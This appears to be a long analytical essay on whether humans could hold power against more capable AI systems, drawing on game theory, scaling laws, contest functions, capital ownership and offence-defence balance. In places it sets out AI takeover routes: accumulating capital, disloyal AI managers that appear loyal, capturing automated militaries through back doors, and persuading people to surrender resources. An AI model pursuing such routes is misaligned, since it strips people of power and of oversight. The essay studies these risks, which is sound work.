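With more than two players, the minimax guarantee disappears. Suppose three people divide 300 coins by majority vote. Any two can agree to take 150 each and leave the third with nothing, so no strategy guarantees anyone even a single coin. The third person can offer one of the others 200 to change sides, and the person now left out can then make a better offer still. Skill at making and breaking alliances is therefore very valuable. The same would be true of a conflict among several AI systems or several groups of people, even if every participant played each two-sided part of it perfectly.

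Real conflicts differ from chess most in their rules, which the participants can change. In a war or a commercial dispute, one side can invent a weapon, recruit an ally or get the law changed. A perfect strategy for one set of rules may not work under another. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports new results for small boards under a rule against repeating any earlier position, and notes that checking a result under a different rule set means solving the board from scratch.

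A version of rock-paper-scissors shows how much one new option can be worth. In it, only one player can also choose "well", which beats rock and scissors (they fall in) and loses to paper (which covers it). The player without the well used to break even by picking each option a third of the time. That strategy now loses a third of a point per round on average against an opponent who always picks the well. The best strategy available is to play rock 3/9 of the time, paper 4/9 and scissors 2/9, which still loses 1/9 of a point per round. The disadvantaged player needs to notice that the old strategy has stopped working and, separately, to get a well too.

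Technological maturity would remove some of this danger, because few new weapons would be left to invent. The weaker side could then study the full list of possible attacks and prepare for each, if it had the resources. Alliances, laws and ownership could keep changing indefinitely.

### Unpredictability and long-range strategy

Another argument is that beyond a certain point nobody can play much better than anyone else, because the world is too unpredictable. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, compares long-range strategy with weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the range grows, until neither does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and politics, where many people react to one another, so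 a plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves, which works in chess, would soon go wrong.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They think an AI engineer may well dominate a human one, while an AI chief executive's advantage would be "much more muted, if any". They therefore think the important comparison is between an AI system with long-term goals and humans who use AI systems built for short-term tasks, not unaided humans.

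Their evidence from human careers is thin. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If raw intelligence were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 at the smallest companies to 0.6 and then 0.85, which suggests that intelligence helps somewhat. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range.

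One reader replied under the essay that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so a sceptic has to show that all of them fail. This puts too much of the burden of proof on the sceptic, since a strategy may exist and still be impossible to recognise in advance. But the reply does expose a gap in the argument, because a long-range strategy can work without long-range prediction. For example, a sailor can adjust the sails every hour even if the weather is unpredictable a month ahead.

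Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* contains the best answer to the claim about unpredictability, although he wrote it to rebut a different claim, that hard computational problems will keep AI weak. He argues that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor so that robots never have to deal with an unfamiliar room. He also argues that small advantages accumulate. He uses Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 and a 2016 rating of 3358 for Komodo, which give Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%.

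### How a small edge can take everything

The compounding argument is clearest with a much smaller edge. Suppose that two players start with 100 units each and bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. The stronger player wins each bet with probability p = 0.51 and loses it with probability q = 0.49. When both start with n units, the stronger player's chance of ending with everything is

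1 / (1 + (q/p)^n)

Here q/p is about 0.961. Its hundredth power is about 0.018, so the stronger player wins everything about 98% of the time. If each player had only one unit, the figure would be 51%. With more units, each side can absorb more losses, so the stronger player's edge has more time to outweigh luck.

| Chance of winning each bet | 10 units each | 100 units each | 1,000 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
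| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50.1% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 51% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |

If the players are equal, as in the top row, repetition helps neither of them. But an advantage of one bet in a thousand, too small to notice in any ordinary test, is nearly decisive when each player starts with 1,000 units. The weaker player does best with a few large bets, because luck then counts for more. Even if the weaker player starts with 10,000 units and the stronger with 100, the stronger still wins everything about 98% of the time, although it takes far longer.

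The same arithmetic makes the draws in correspondence chess less reassuring. If the players stake one unit on each game, and 98% of games are drawn while the stronger side wins the other 2%, the weaker player loses 0.02 units per game on average, as in the betting example, and never wins anything back. The weaker player's 100 units would last about 5,000 games. A rating gap of 7 points is harmless in a championship because every game starts with all 32 pieces, but it would be ruinous if each loss left the player one pawn short in all later games.

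Whether a small edge matters depends heavily on whether losses carry over. The betting model assumes that they do, that neither player has any other income, and that the weaker player can't walk away. With 100 units each and a 51% edge, the contest takes about 4,800 bets on average, or thirteen years at one a day. An outside income of only 0.02 units per bet would make up the weaker player's average loss. A party that could refuse to bet, or deter others from forcing it to, might keep its 100 units indefinitely. The edge also has to last. Human rivals usually learn from their defeats, which erodes each other's advantages, but a capability gap that froze at technological maturity could preserve the same edge for millions of years.

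This narrows the disagreement with Barak and Edelman. The compounding argument requires only a reliable advantage in many short-range decisions, where they expect AI to be strongest, and not foresight about the distant future. Their best reply is that people would also have short-range AI and so would make those decisions equally well. That could be true, but unpredictability alone would not protect anyone. Human safety would then depend on continued access to AI systems about as good as the other side's, and on those systems working for the people who use them.

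### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting contests are a natural place to look for a ceiling set by chance. If chance decides much of what happens, a perfect forecaster would beat a good one by only a little. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It combines each team's forecasts and calculates a head-to-head score, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better.

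| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest difference statistically insignificant, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in more than nine seasons out of ten. Bots improved greatly between 2025 and 2026 and then reached almost exactly the professionals' level. Perhaps they stopped there because both teams are now close to the best that anyone can do with public information. Or perhaps the bots are still improving and will overtake the professionals, and the two teams just happened to be level in the last two seasons.

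Other results from 2026 fit either account. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported near-equality on a separate benchmark (superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that in late August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which humans and bots enter as individuals, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Agence France-Presse reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. Yet in Wilson's comparison of individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the leading forecasters have hit the same ceiling, unless the ranking is mostly luck. The bots are gaining here too, since nine of the ten professionals had beaten every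 bot in the spring.

Further seasons should help, because a bot team held back by noise would stay near zero, while one that was still improving would move clearly above it. But these contests are too small to detect the slight edge that matters when gains compound. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. At the same level of confidence, it takes nearly 10,000 bets to tell a player who wins 51% of even bets from one who wins 50%. The questions also resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about the long-range strategy that Barak and Edelman had in mind. And the forecasters can only predict events, whereas a party to a real conflict can try to change them.

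## How power grows with compute, energy and matter

At technological maturity, nobody can get ahead by inventing something, so a side that wants more power needs more resources. How much power those resources bring depends on m, the returns to resources in the formula power = q × R^m. Researchers have measured something very like m for board games, and economists who study conflict have worked out what different values of m would mean.

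### Measured returns to compute

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs varied in size and training time. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time.

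Jones pointed out that a much simpler game has the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps skill at Hex consists of having a larger pool of strategies to choose from, though Jones acknowledged that the match might be a coincidence.

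The physicists Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, put such results into one formula. If C1 and C2 are the two players' training compute, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + (C2/C1)^m)

They found an m of 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, and calculated about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data. They could not explain the difference, which is large in practice. A player with ten times its opponent's compute wins 78% of the points when m is 0.55 and 95% when m is 1.3. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that strength also rises as a power of resources in Oware and checkers, at least over part of the range.

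In every game, the gains stop at perfect play. In Connect Four, the trend broke once programs came within about ten Elo points of a perfect solver, and further resources did not improve play. Bigger games leave more room for improvement. Jones found that the compute needed for perfect Hex rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one cell per side, from three-by-three up to nine-by-nine. If that pattern continued, a nineteen-by-nineteen board would need about 280 million times as much compute as a nine-by-nine one. Wars and economies have far more possible moves than either game, which is a reason to expect extra compute to remain useful in them long after it stops helping in Connect Four.

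The returns for general-purpose AI are much less certain. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. Most of the current growth in effective compute comes from better chips and algorithms, and it would end at maturity because techniques would stop improving. Spending on hardware could keep rising without new inventions, but at today's pace it would soon exceed the size of the whole economy.

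### A smarter mind or more copies

Compute can go into training a better mind, letting it think for longer, or running more copies of it. These uses are partly interchangeable. In Jones's experiments with game-playing programs, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to play equally well.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if AI companies used all their gains to run more copies, the number of AI workers they could run would grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Forethought thinks the 25-fold figure underestimates how fast useful work would grow, because fewer but smarter systems would often achieve more. It notes that in some fields, exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

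In Jones's game of random numbers, copies would be as good as a bigger mind. Two players with 100 numbers each can pool them and do as well as one player with 200, provided they can tell which number is highest. Much real work is like this, such as testing a million candidate drugs or searching a program for bugs. For other work, copies are not as good as a better mind. Ten average surgeons can perform ten ordinary operations at once, but together they may still be unable to perform one that is beyond each of them. The m of a whole civilisation therefore depends on its mix of tasks and on how well it chooses between better minds and more of them.

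### Contest success functions

Economists use a contest success function to turn each side's resources into its chance of winning, or its share of the prize. The commonest version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying:

share of side 1 = R1^m / (R1^m + R2^m)

This is the formula for board games again, with resources in place of compute. To allow for unequal capability, multiply each side's term by its q, which makes a side's share its power divided by the total. With equal q, the shares of the richer side are:

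| Resource advantage | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

At m = 0.5, a side with a tenth of its rival's resources can still expect almost a quarter of the prize. At m = 2, it can expect about 1%. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain why m varies. They suppose that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and that the better performance wins. For a suitable distribution of luck, this produces Tullock's formula, in which a higher m means that luck matters less. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery. As m approaches infinity, it becomes an auction in which the higher bidder takes everything and the loser still pays. A lawsuit has a low m if the judge is erratic and a high m if the judge always rewards the more thorough legal team. A weaker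 party therefore benefits from being in a contest with a lower m, as well as from having more to spend.

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) objected that Tullock's formula makes surrender and peace impossible. A side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. If both sides disarmed, either could take the whole prize with a single soldier, so neither would stay disarmed. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two sides' resources:

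share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(R2 − R1)))

In the difference formula, k sets how sharply the outcome responds to the difference between the amounts the two sides commit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more commits about 66 units, and the other commits nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where everyone is well informed, and the difference formula suited conflicts with hiding places, poor information and victors who get tired. In such conflicts, the winner has to use some resources to find and carry off the last of the spoils.

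The difference formula gives a side that surrenders a larger share than the ratio formula does, but the weaker side's share shrinks as both sides grow in proportion. Suppose AI systems commit 20 units and humans 10. With k at 0.04, the AI systems' share is 60%. If both sides grow tenfold, to 200 and 100, it rises to 98%. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, it would be 67% in both cases. A constant resource ratio would therefore not guarantee a stable balance of power, because in some kinds of conflict the outcome depends on the absolute difference in resources, which would keep growing. Nobody has measured which formula, or what values of m or k, would describe a conflict between humans and AI systems.

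### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, derived a harsher rule for battles during the First World War. Where every soldier can shoot at any enemy, a larger force has two advantages. It fires more shots, and the enemy's shots are spread over more targets. Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing, and from that assumption it follows that

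fighting strength = quality per unit × (number of units)²

A force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs nine times the quality per unit to be evenly matched, where quality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. If 300 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the finish, the larger force has about 283 left (the square root of 300² − 100²). Where fighters can only engage one at a time, as in a narrow pass, strength rises with the number of units rather than its square, so three times the quality is enough.

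In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case of the ratio formula, with m at infinity. They also leave out cover, reinforcements and retreat. But they show how hard it is for quality to make up for a large shortage of numbers. A force outnumbered 30 to 1 would need 900 times the quality, which no weapon could provide at maturity if both sides already had the best ones. By the same law, if AI-controlled machines were a hundred times as effective as human-controlled ones, humans could match them with ten times as many machines. Hardly anyone expects humans to have the larger number for long, because factories can multiply faster than people.

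### How shares move

A small difference in growth rates, if it lasts, makes wealth very unequal. For example, two owners who start with equal wealth will eventually have very unequal wealth if one's grows continuously at 5% a year and the other's at 3%.

| Years | Ratio of faster to slower owner | Slower owner's share | Slower owner's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 4.5 times |
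| 100 | 7.4 to 1 | 12% | 20 times |
| 200 | 55 to 1 | 1.8% | about 400 times |
| 400 | about 3,000 to 1 | 0.03% | about 160,000 times |

If growth compounds once a year, the ratio after 200 years is 47 to 1. The slower owner is never poor in absolute terms, but by then the faster owner could outbid it for nearly anything they both wanted.

In this example the gap in growth rates stays at two percentage points, but it might widen. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes an economy in which output pays for more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Under the paper's simplest equation, if one economy starts at twice the size of another, it is six times as large as the other when the larger economy has grown fivefold, and 51 times as large when the larger economy has grown fiftyfold.

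Forethought, writing about countries, identified several things that slow this process. Countries that trade grow together, so a leader with less than half of world output can't outgrow a trading bloc of everyone else. Followers can also copy the leader's inventions, and Forethought is unsure whether a leader could prevent this. At the limits of technology the followers would catch up, unless the leader had already claimed most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take 60% of those resources or nearly all of them.

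### Who owns the machines

This arithmetic is the same whether the owners are people or AI systems. If people own the data centres and the AI systems in them work as the owners wish, the compute counts towards the human R, however capable the systems are. AI systems could become a million times as capable as people while people still owned all the capital, and the widening capability gap would then make those owners richer.

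In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the accumulation of capital has limited itself in the past. More hammers made each hammer less valuable and each worker more valuable, and capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. After full automation, robots can use the hammers, so Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share would rise towards 100%. Almost everything would eventually belong, they conclude, to whoever was richest at the transition, saved the most and invested best for the long run.

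"Humans own the compute" could therefore be true even if most humans own none of it. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the richest 1% hold 54% of the public shares that American households own. Poorer families often hold their wealth in a house, which contributes little to making robots.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. People stop adding capital when it no longer earns enough to cover depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at perhaps 3–5% a year. For capital's share to reach 100%, he argues, returns would have to stay above this combined level forever, however much capital there was. Scarce land or energy could push them below it. So could obsolescence, because investors need compensation when next year's chip makes this year's nearly worthless. Capital's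 share might then settle at 60% or 70%.

At technological maturity, next year's chip would be no better than this year's, so the objection about obsolescence would largely disappear. The objection about resources would grow stronger, because land, energy and matter would become the main constraint once technology could no longer improve. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel presume that this share will rise to 100% as technology nears its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The owners of sunlight and raw materials would then collect nearly all income, and shares in a once-famous AI company might be worth little unless the company had bought such resources.

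The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the essay's assumptions but rejects the assumptions, most importantly that humans remain the owners. In *Dos Capital*, he finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as future holders of great wealth but not AI systems. By their own reasoning, wealth will end up with whoever saves most and invests best, and an AI system that spends only on its own upkeep and never dies would be very hard to beat at either. If the law lets AI systems own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all the capital. If it doesn't, they will struggle to do business and may see no reason to respect a property system that excludes them. He also doubts that human property rights would survive such a change.

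This is a serious problem for any forecast that humans will live off their investments. It is less of a problem for Trammell and Patel, who set out to explore what would follow from full automation if ownership continued roughly as it is now.

### Owners and abler agents

Human ownership could also shrink without any law or seizure. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the blogger Beren compares future human owners with the landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost their dominance within 200 years, peacefully in many countries. He attributes this partly to new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, that landowners did not understand. Investors could not spread their money over the whole economy, because most of the growth came from firms that did not yet exist. Landlords also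 couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they charged too little rent and the industrialists kept the difference.

Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only the families that survived and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty.

Beren adds that keeping control of a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless owners capture all the value it creates, because even a 1% leak to AI systems compounds. That is right in the very long run, but the size of the leak matters enormously. Suppose that AI systems keep some fraction of the income from human capital, and that both sides reinvest everything at the same return. When the economy has grown G-fold, humans own G^(−leak) of it:

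| Income that leaks to AI systems | Human share after thousandfold growth | Human share after trillionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 76% |
| 10% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |

With a 1% leak to newcomers, humans would keep most of the economy for longer than anyone can sensibly plan for. Beren thinks newcomers take closer to 50% in practice, and at that rate humans would own almost none of the economy once it had grown a thousandfold.

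Maturity should reduce the part of the leak that comes from novelty, because owners have time to learn what each asset is worth once new industries stop appearing. But managers would still know more about a business than its shareholders do, which was Beren's last point. Shareholders can usually sack a manager who behaves very badly, but they can't follow the daily decisions. If the managers are AI systems that think much faster than people and deal mostly with one another, people could hold every share and still have little say in what the companies do. In the formula, R would then have passed to the AI systems even though humans kept title.

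How bad this would be depends on which goals the AI systems pursue. One commenter on Beren's essay argued that if developers solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their owners intend) at a competitive cost, the owners' disadvantage disappears. The aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This seems correct, and it means a share register is poor evidence of who has power. Owners would need a way to tell loyal management from disloyal management that convincingly appeared loyal.

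### What would stop the widening

Low returns to resources make a widening resource gap less important, but they don't stop the gap from widening. At m = 0.5, a resource ratio of 3,000 to 1 still gives a power ratio of about 55 to 1, and the power ratio keeps rising as the resource ratio does.

Physics would eventually slow exponential growth, which needs ever more matter and energy. Once technique has stopped improving, a civilisation can get more of them only by spreading out. The volume of a sphere that expands at a constant speed grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. Suppose that humans spread in one direction at 40% of the speed of light and AI systems in another at 80%. If neither got in the other's way, the AI systems' territory would approach eight times the size of the humans' and stay near that ratio. If the AI systems cut off human expansion,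 the ratio would rise again.

Political rules could stop the widening sooner. Trammell and Patel show that inequality would level off if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Where savings and returns differ, they recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. Even a small transfer can stop the ratio between two owners' wealth from rising. In the example of owners whose wealth grows at 5% and 3% a year, suppose the faster one gives the slower one 0.1% of its wealth each year, and the slower one invests it. The transfer has little effect at first, but its effect grows with the ratio. Once the faster owner has 19 times as much wealth, the transfer adds 1.9 percentage points to the slower owner's growth, so both grow at 4.9% and the ratio stops rising. The slower owner's final share is the yearly levy divided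 by the original difference in growth rates, so a levy of 0.1% gives it 5% of their combined wealth and a levy of 1% gives it half.

The levy would be hard to collect. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile after automation, since robot factories need no local workers and could move to low-tax countries, international waters or space. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow every country that wanted to punish it. Land and sunlight can't move, so they are better to tax. A tax on natural resources could raise only about 5% of world income today, but it could raise nearly all of world income at maturity if natural resources earned nearly all income by then.

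Trammell and Patel also suggest making the biggest savers spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. Mowshowitz thinks this would cause vast waste, with owners destroying matter and energy to comply. Trammell and Patel's opposite suggestion, a limit on how fast people may spend, looks more useful at maturity. Once every resource within reach has an owner, the gap can widen peacefully only if somebody sells or gives something away. If humans could spend the income from their share of the Sun's energy but never sell the share itself, they would keep the same fraction indefinitely, as long as AI systems did not take it from them.

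## When a weaker party can hold what it has

A rule against selling resources would protect humans only if AI systems could not seize those resources. That depends on how much harder it is to seize them than to hold them. If seizing them is much harder, humans could keep what they own even if they lag well behind in capability, but if the difficulty is similar, a capability gap can soon turn into a gap in power.

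### A threshold for safety

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Call this ratio k. If it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of forces, k is 3. Now suppose that a party holds a share s of all resources and that everyone else attacks it together with the remaining 1 − s. The party can hold out if k × s is greater than 1 − s, or in other words if

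s > 1 / (1 + k)

A party is therefore safe with more than 25% of all resources if k is 3, and with more than 1% if k is 99.

The rule assumes that both sides can commit all their resources to the fight and that k is the same for large and small forces. It also has a sharp cut-off, unlike contest success functions, which leave the weaker side some chance. For humans facing AI systems, its most doubtful assumption is that the defender's technique is as good as the attacker's. If each unit of resources achieves g times as much for the attacker, the threshold rises to g / (g + k).

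| Cost ratio k | Safe share, equal technique | Attacker 10 times as effective | Attacker 100 times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 25% | 77% | 97% |
| 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A capability gap of 100 thus almost exactly cancels a defensive advantage of 99. Humans could keep g close to 1 if AI systems as good as the attacker's defended them and stayed loyal. Some defences also need little skill. For example, an attacker can't outguess a target that moves at random, just as no one can outguess a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors.

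A party below the threshold may still be safe if attacking it would cost more than the attacker could gain. Suppose humans spend a fraction d of their resources on defence. With equal technique, an attacker must spend k × d times everything the humans own to take it. At k = 3, the attacker makes a loss once humans spend over a third of their resources on defence. At k = 99, just over 1% is enough. The attacker's wealth doesn't change these fractions, but its technique does. If the attacker were ten times as effective, humans would have to spend ten times as much. Making an attack unprofitable only deters attackers who want resources. An AI system that wanted humans out of the way, perhaps because it feared what they might do later, could accept the loss.

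### When both sides spend more

In practice k changes with the size of the forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border gives little protection because an attacker can go around it, so doubling the budget to finish the wall much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

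Their model of an invasion has a front with ten points where the attack could come. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's force there, and neither side can usefully fit more than one unit at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. If both sides have the same number of units, the results are:

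| Units on each side | Attacking units that get through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

More spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is just enough to stop a full unit of attacking troops. A much larger attacker would do no better, since its extra troops wouldn't fit. In this model, safety requires a fixed amount of defence, not a fixed share of the world's resources, which helps a party whose share is shrinking. But the model covers only one round of fighting, and a far richer attacker could attack repeatedly until the defences wore out.

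Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a system has ten unknown flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. If each finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the average is 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. In the long run, defenders win if they can find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

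The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every weak point. Missile defence is probably an exception, because interceptors get in each other's way and can't form a solid wall. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, then on average two missiles get through when ten are fired at a ship with ten interceptors, and 200 get through when 1,000 are fired at a ship with 1,000. Defensive drones, by contrast, can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large drone swarms would eventually favour the defender.

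### Nuclear deterrence

A party that can't stop an attack may still be able to make the attacker regret it. Forethought classes nuclear weapons as defence-dominant, although they shield nothing, because even a much more powerful aggressor does not want to be bombed. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Suppose a country hides 300 warheads and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three warheads would survive, and the enemy would have only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300. If the warheads were on hidden submarines, building more missiles would not help the enemy find them.

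The 5% figure assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. A new way to detect submarines could expose all of them at once, and a far more capable opponent is most likely to discover it. Good missile defence would also weaken deterrence, because a state that had it could strike first without fearing retaliation. Forethought points out that a rival who expected this might attack before the defences were ready.

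Deterrence also requires an opponent that has something it is unwilling to lose. AI systems that kept copies of themselves in many places might see the destruction of ten data centres as a tolerable, repairable loss. Humans would also have to convince these systems that the threat was real, even though carrying it out might kill a great many people. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could let people commit irrevocably to retaliating. Such a commitment would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic.

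### Star systems at technological maturity

William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025) that defence could one day gain a permanent advantage. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody invented a way to overcome them, but at technological maturity there would be nothing left to invent. If star systems were then much easier to hold than to take, whoever received them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might later trade or give some away, but the first allocation would still greatly influence the final one. It would therefore matter a great deal whether star systems were given to the first arrivals, sold to the highest bidders or divided under an agreed plan.

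That allocation could happen early. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output, according to Forethought's work on the intelligence explosion.

MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not defence-dominant, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move resources across light years, probably in full view of the defender. The defender could surround the system with dust, which is dangerous to anything that hits it at close to the speed of light. The defender could also threaten to destroy its own resources if attacked, leaving nothing worth taking.

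Light delay gives the defender another advantage. An attacker sees a target where it was when the light left it, and a laser beam takes just as long to reach the target. The table shows how far a target would be from its expected position if it changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after the attacker's last view of it. The figures ignore gravity.

| Distance to the target | Total delay | Distance from expected position |
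|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres |
| Earth to Mars, on average | 25 minutes | 1.5 km |
| A star four light years away | 8 years | 250,000 km |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda and concludes that the attacker would use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to win. Lasers would arrive without warning but would miss anything that moved unpredictably. Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light could steer towards moving targets, but the defender would need only to push them off course. To make a projectile that can't correct its course miss by 10,000 km, the defender must push it sideways by 0.3 metres per second with a year's notice, or 2,800 metres per second with an hour's notice.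 Invasion fleets would have to slow down before they arrived, and their exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years.

This supports MacAskill's claim less than it first appears to, because MacAskill is writing about star systems and Millidge mostly about galaxies. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light gives up to 280,000 years' warning. Launched from a star four light years away, the same projectile gives about five months' warning, or 15 days if it travels at 99% of the speed of light. Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage for the defender.

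Millidge also assumes two sides with roughly equal resources, capability and caution, so his analysis doesn't show whether humans with a thousandth of the AI systems' resources could hold a star system. Neither he nor MacAskill estimates k. Millidge's ideal defender scatters into billions of moving habitats and gives up the dense clusters of computers in which minds could think fastest. Humans who scattered like this would be harder to destroy but would achieve less with the same resources.

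### Attacks that bypass physical defences

Distance and dust clouds don't protect against hacking or persuasion. Millidge leaves both out of his analysis, although he expects hacking to favour defenders in the long run, because the mathematics of encryption strongly favours them when the two sides are evenly matched. Humans might not be evenly matched with AIs, and they would probably depend on automated defences that they couldn't fully check themselves. Forethought's list of ways to capture an automated military includes back doors, secret instructions from insiders and cyberattacks. A captured army could then fight for the attacker, so an apparent 99-to-1 defensive advantage could disappear suddenly.

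Persuasion might take even fewer resources. MacAskill notes that ideas could keep spreading even if territory never changed hands, and he sees this as a way for a frozen society to keep deliberating and changing. But if ideas can still spread, a much more persuasive AI system could talk people into giving away their star systems. People might respond by distrusting every argument from an AI system, which would protect their property but also cut them off from good advice.

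Unknown physics could overturn this analysis. Millidge's conclusions depend on there being no wormholes or faster-than-light travel. Jordan Stone, writing on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Stone is not sure any defence could exist. Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest, but someone reckless enough could use it for blackmail. We don't know whether it is possible, though a mature civilisation presumably would.

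### Defending a few sites on Earth

Nearly everything that protects a scattered civilisation in space is missing on Earth. Cities, farms and power stations can't move to avoid an attack, and the planet's orbit is predictable far into the future. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that the advantage belongs to a mature, dispersed and wary civilisation, and that humanity is currently the opposite. He thinks people could almost certainly place backups of civilisation in random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years.

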